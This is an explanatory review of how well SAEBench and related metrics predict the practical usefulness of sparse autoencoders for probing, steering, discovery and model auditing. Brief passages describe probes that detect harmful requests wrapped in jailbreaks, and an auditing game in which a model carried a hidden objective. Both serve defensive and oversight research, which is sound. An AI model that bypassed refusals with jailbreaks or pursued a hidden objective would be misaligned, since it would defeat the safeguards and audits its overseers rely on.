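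A TPP score of 0.17 at 50 latents is not reliably better than one of 0.09 when each comes from a single run. Autointerpretation scores are much more stable in SAEBench than in the experiments of van der Ben and colleagues, because SAEBench averages over 1,000 latents instead of ranking them one by one.

RAVEL is steady for a different reason. It averages a cause score and an isolation score, and these must move in opposite directions, since each had a standard deviation of nearly 0.02, about 20 times the standard deviation of their average. This would happen if some runs copied more latents than others.

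### Do the scores improve with training?

Chanin next trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them 28 times during training. Scores on probing, autointerpretation and RAVEL rose. SCR and TPP scores, when measured by removing 500 latents, fell for all four SAEs. At the standard setting of 10 latents, SCR scores also fell for both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens.

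Chanin assumes that training improves a dictionary, and so treats a score that falls during training as a clear warning about the metric. But training lowers a loss that rewards absorption and hedging, so a dictionary could get worse at separating concepts while its reconstruction improves. A falling SCR score might partly reflect real damage to the dictionary.

Chanin also used these runs to measure how well each score distinguishes between dictionaries. He divided the spread of the four dictionaries' average scores by the amount one dictionary's score typically varies between checkpoints. The ratio was 14 for squared error, 5.4–6.6 for probing on 113 datasets, at most 4.2 for probing on five datasets, 2.6 for RAVEL and 1.8 for autointerpretation.

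Researchers usually compare dictionaries that are much more alike than these four. Chanin therefore trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in how many nested prefixes each training step used, with three seeds per variant. The choice of variant explained more than 20% of the variance in only seven of 34 scores. Four of these seven measure reconstruction or dead latents, two are versions of probing on 113 datasets, and the last is RAVEL. For SCR with 10 latents, the choice of variant explained 9% of the variance. Rankings from different metrics were moderately correlated for the four dissimilar dictionaries (an average rank correlation of 0.44) but hardly correlated for the four similar ones (0.08).

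These variants may be about equally good at representing concepts, so a metric that can't separate them isn't necessarily flawed. But on most of these scores, a small gain from a single training run is little evidence of an improvement.

### Do better dictionaries score higher?

A repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing. To check for this, Chanin used SynthSAEBench, where the true features are known, and trained 35 dictionaries, covering five designs at seven values of L0. The audit assumes that each dictionary, which has 4,096 latents, learns roughly the 4,096 most common features. Chanin built synthetic versions of probing, TPP and SCR and compared their rankings of the dictionaries with the ranking by MCC, the average similarity between latents and true features. The table gives the rank correlations.

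| Test | Few latents | More | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing for a common feature (1, 4, 16 latents) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Probing for a combination of common and rare features (1, 4, 16) | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| TPP on common features (10, 100, 500) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP on rare features (10, 100, 500) | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| SCR (10, 100, 500) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Probing scores tracked the dictionaries' true quality reasonably well. TPP scores at the standard setting did not track it at all for features the dictionaries should have learned, but did better for rare features they should have missed. The correlation between SCR scores and true quality went from usefully positive to strongly negative as the test removed more latents.

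Chanin also built a perfect dictionary, with the true directions of the 4,096 common features and exactly the right firing strengths. Even at SCR's best setting, 11 of the 35 trained dictionaries scored higher than this one. A likely reason is that SCR removes a fixed number of latents, ten at this setting, but in these tasks only one or two of a perfect dictionary's latents represent the unwanted attribute. The other eight or nine are unrelated to the attribute or merely correlated with it, and removing them can hurt the classifier.

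This is the strongest evidence in the audit because it doesn't depend on whether training improves a dictionary, but it uses artificial data. Across three variants of the synthetic model, SCR's correlation with quality among trained dictionaries ranged from −0.10 to 0.90, though each estimate comes from only five dictionaries.

Chanin recommends avoiding SCR and TPP and considers probing on 113 datasets the most reliable of the scores. But with 16 latents, nearly every trained dictionary detected single common features with over 99% accuracy, even though their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Probing therefore makes it much easier to identify a bad dictionary than to pick the best of several good ones.

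### What remains of the Matryoshka lead?

Without SCR and TPP, Matryoshka SAEs lead on three evaluations instead of five. The gap that Bussmann and colleagues measured on absorption is too large to be noise. RAVEL is repeatable enough to detect even small differences. Sparse probing provides the weakest evidence of the three, because SAEBench used the five-dataset version and all designs scored within a narrow range.

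Matryoshka SAEs also came first on SynthSAEBench, which doesn't rely on SCR or TPP. But the benchmark's feature hierarchies suit nested dictionaries like Matryoshka SAEs, and their lead disappeared under Korznikov and colleagues' training settings.

The evidence favours Matryoshka SAEs for keeping general and specific concepts apart at commonly used L0 values, but it doesn't establish a general advantage. Their lead in SAEBench often disappeared above an L0 of 200, and their advantage on SCR didn't appear in Pythia-160M. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs, including Matryoshka, on 113 datasets. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

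### Detecting known concepts

Comparing dictionaries with each other also doesn't show whether any of them beats a simpler method. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this with questions such as whether a headline appeared on the front page, whether a sentence is grammatical and whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They used Gemma-2-9B's activation on the last token of each text and repeated the main experiments on Llama-3.1-8B.

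The SAE probe is a k-sparse probe that uses 16 or 128 latents. The baselines use the activation directly. They are logistic regression, logistic regression on the activation's principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. The measure is AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one.

A researcher who tries many SAE probes and reports the best test result will find some wins by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues avoid this by imitating a researcher who, for each dataset, picks the method with the best AUC on validation data. They record that method's AUC on separate test data, and compare the results with and without SAE probes among the available methods.

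| Condition | Result of adding SAE probes |
|---|---|
| Up to 1,024 balanced training examples | Chosen for 14 of 113 datasets; average AUC fell slightly |
| 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average improvement |
| 5% to 95% positive examples | No average improvement |

In two other conditions, the validation data would have been misleading, so the study compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe gave no average improvement when up to half of the training labels were wrong. It often did worse when the test texts differed systematically from the training texts, for example in language.

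One latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the texts into French, because it didn't fire on the French phrase. The researchers also had a language model rank the latents in some probes by relevance. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised AUC by 0.024 and 0.052 on two tasks, much less than the probes had lost when conditions changed. Irrelevant latents were therefore a smaller problem than relevant latents with too narrow a meaning.

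Earlier work at Anthropic found a small advantage for SAE probes that take each latent's maximum over the whole text. Kantamneni and colleagues reproduced a version of this on 60 datasets, where such probes beat last-token baselines 19.6% of the time. The share fell to 8.7% when the baselines could also learn which tokens to attend to, so the apparent advantage came largely from a weak baseline.

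*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a forum post about the project, concludes that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for the tasks people care about. The comparison of eight designs supports this, since years of better reconstruction had not clearly improved probing.

### Detecting harmful requests

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind chose a task directly relevant to safety, detecting whether a user wants something harmful even when the prompt includes a jailbreak (text meant to get around the model's refusals). They trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks absent from the training data. Some test prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

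Linear probes on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B were nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A single latent could not fit even the training data. About 20 latents fit it and also worked on new prompts of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the dictionaries further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

The team lowered the priority of fundamental research on SAEs, citing this result and the failures elsewhere in probing, steering and unlearning. It did not abandon SAEs, and Google DeepMind later released Gemma Scope 2.

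Marks, an Anthropic interpretability researcher who worked on *Sparse Feature Circuits* and SAEBench, objected that the experiment tests the wrong claim. Even a perfect dictionary might not make sparse probes generalise better than ordinary ones, because a classifier that depends on few concepts is not necessarily more robust. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their own work.

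The objection is a good one for the sparse probes, but it doesn't apply to another of DeepMind's results. A linear probe on the full SAE reconstruction also did significantly worse than one on the original activation. If the dictionary had missed nothing, the reconstruction would have matched the activation exactly and the two probes would have performed the same. The dictionary had evidently discarded information about harmful intent, so the unexplained part of the activation mattered for a practical task.

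Marks thinks a fairer test is to have a person read the latents and decide which ones a classifier may use, as in the biographies experiment. The person has to understand the latents but doesn't need texts labelled by gender. However, deleting gendered words from the biographies later turned out to work too. Marks accepts that this makes the original success less impressive, but maintains that the approach could still help where nobody can collect data that separates the wanted signal from the unwanted one. Another participant in the discussion doubted that such cases would arise often, given how much effort interpretability itself takes.

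### Steering towards known concepts

*AxBench* (2025) compared SAEs with simple alternatives at detection and steering. According to Peng and colleagues' summary, it used 500 concepts and generated texts with and without each one. At least four methods detected the concepts better than SAEs did, including logistic regression on the activations and asking a language model.

For steering, the model had to work a concept into its answer to an unrelated request, such as mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge when asked "where should I visit today?" The SAE method raised the activation of the latent that best predicted the concept's presence. Prompting and fine-tuning both did better. Prompting's success is unsurprising, because developers train these models to follow instructions, and mentioning a topic is an easy one.

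Later work suggests that much of the gap came from the choice of latent. Arad and colleagues had earlier raised SAE scores on AxBench by keeping only latents with a strong effect on the output. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, May 2026) used a supervised procedure to select and label latents, and its SAEs came close to AxBench's reference result for LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains only a small correction to the model's weights.

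This is good evidence that the dictionaries contained useful steering directions that the original method did not select. It is weaker evidence that SAEs are a practical way to steer models, because one advantage of SAEs is that they find concepts without labels. Someone who has labels can also use them to fine-tune the model or compute a steering direction.

Jørgensen and Hansen also found that latents chosen only for their interpretability had a surprisingly strong effect on the labelled concept. A low L0 did not seem crucial for this, contrary to an earlier finding by Wang and colleagues. If this result holds up, a dictionary that looks too dense by the usual standards could still be good for steering.

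### Discovering unknown concepts

In all these comparisons, the researcher names the concept in advance. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are better suited to tasks where the goal is to discover the concept. For example, a logistic regression can detect surprise in headlines once someone thinks to look for it, but it can't list concepts that might make people click.

Their main example is a method by Movva and colleagues for generating hypotheses from text. It trains an SAE on embeddings of the texts, selects the latents that best predict an outcome such as clicks, and has a language model describe them. Each description becomes a hypothesis, for example that headlines about protests attract more readers. The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, word sequences, direct prompting and the same procedure without an SAE. Raters also found its hypotheses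 more helpful.

Lindsey and colleagues provide another example in their work on how a language model writes a rhyming couplet. After a first line ending in "grab it", the model already had active units for words that rhyme with "it" and for "rabbit", the word that would end the next line. They used interventions to confirm that the model was planning ahead. The units came from a close relative of the SAE, one that predicts the output of later layers, so the result supports sparse dictionaries in general more than SAEs in particular.

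Other researchers have used the approach to compare models and to examine training data. In one comparison, a 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model was better than the 7-billion one at archaic spellings in historical texts. Movva and colleagues found that human raters, whose judgements are used to train chatbots, often preferred toxic responses and tended to reject ones that stressed environmental sustainability.

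Flaws in a latent matter less for discovery than for monitoring, because in discovery the researcher can check the result without using the latent. If a latent for protests misses half of the headlines about protests, a researcher can still label all the headlines directly and test whether protests predict clicks. A monitor that relied on this latent would miss half of the cases.

That check catches false leads but doesn't reveal missed ones. A concept may never reach the list of candidates if it has no latent or if its cases are scattered among narrower latents. This matters little to someone studying headlines, but it is a serious problem for an auditor who needs to know whether a model has a dangerous tendency.

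The evidence that SAEs help with discovery is promising but narrow. One of the two main examples comes from a co-author of the paper that makes the argument, and simple methods have matched SAEs in several other cases. Smith and colleagues used SAE probes to find formatting differences between their harmful and harmless prompts, such as brackets at the end, but think they could have found them without SAEs given more time. Kantamneni and colleagues used a latent to discover that the AI-written texts in one dataset ended in a full stop more often. They could have learned this from an ordinary probe, which fired mostly on punctuation when they ran it on other text.

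In another dataset, a latent for ungrammatical text gave reason to suspect that some labels were wrong. The majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000. On the mislabelled sentences, the latent did much better than logistic regression. Their accuracy over all sentences was about the same, so the latent must have done worse on the correctly labelled ones. Logistic regression had also flagged many of the errors.

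An SAE still has practical advantages over a probe for this kind of debugging. Its latents can separate cues that a probe may mix into a single direction, and public dictionaries often come with descriptions of their latents.

Model audits are a natural application for SAEs because auditors don't know in advance what they will find. In an auditing game at Anthropic, teams tried to uncover an objective that other researchers had hidden in a model. SAEs had seemed valuable there, but Marks reports that semantic search, which finds training texts by their meaning, proved a good baseline. Semantic search works only for auditors who have the training data. The game is therefore evidence that SAEs are one source of leads, but not that they beat simpler methods. In a November 2026 survey of the field, Barez and colleagues still consider it unclear whether current mechanistic methods are sufficient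 for the failures that behavioural tests miss.

### Which scores predict which uses?

An experiment in the audit shows why no single score can cover every use. Chanin shuffled the decoder of a public dictionary, so that each latent fired as before but was paired with another latent's direction. This made the dictionary useless for editing or steering. The probing score on 113 datasets stayed at 0.881 and the autointerpretation score at 0.790, because neither uses the decoder. RAVEL fell from 0.697 to 0.290, and SCR from 0.208 to about zero. SCR can therefore detect a broken dictionary, even though it ranks working ones badly.

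A dictionary with a random encoder and a similar L0 still scored 0.745 on the probing test. Korznikov and colleagues also found high probing scores for random encoders, so a probing score means little without a random-encoder baseline.

| Use | Score with some support | How strong the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a known concept | Probing on many datasets | Strong, because the score measures the use itself |
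| Steering with a latent | That latent's effect on the output | Mixed: it helped Arad and colleagues but not Liu and colleagues |
| Editing one fact at a time | RAVEL | Direct, but only for facts about cities and Nobel laureates |
| Tracing a computation | Rise in downstream loss | Indirect: a large rise means that the trace leaves out something important |
| Removing an unwanted correlation | None | SCR tests this use but ranks dictionaries unreliably |
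| Discovering unknown concepts | None | No SAEBench evaluation counts useful discoveries |

Even the strong entry for detection only helps to choose between dictionaries. Someone with labelled examples should usually train an ordinary probe instead.

The gap in the last row matters most because the case for SAEs is strongest in discovery. Autointerpretation comes closest to filling it, since a latent with a misleading description gives a misleading hypothesis, but a dictionary can have thousands of clearly described latents that predict nothing of interest. The experiments of Movva and colleagues suggest a more direct test. Researchers could run several dictionaries on the same texts, count how many of the resulting hypotheses hold up on new data, and check which existing scores predict that count.
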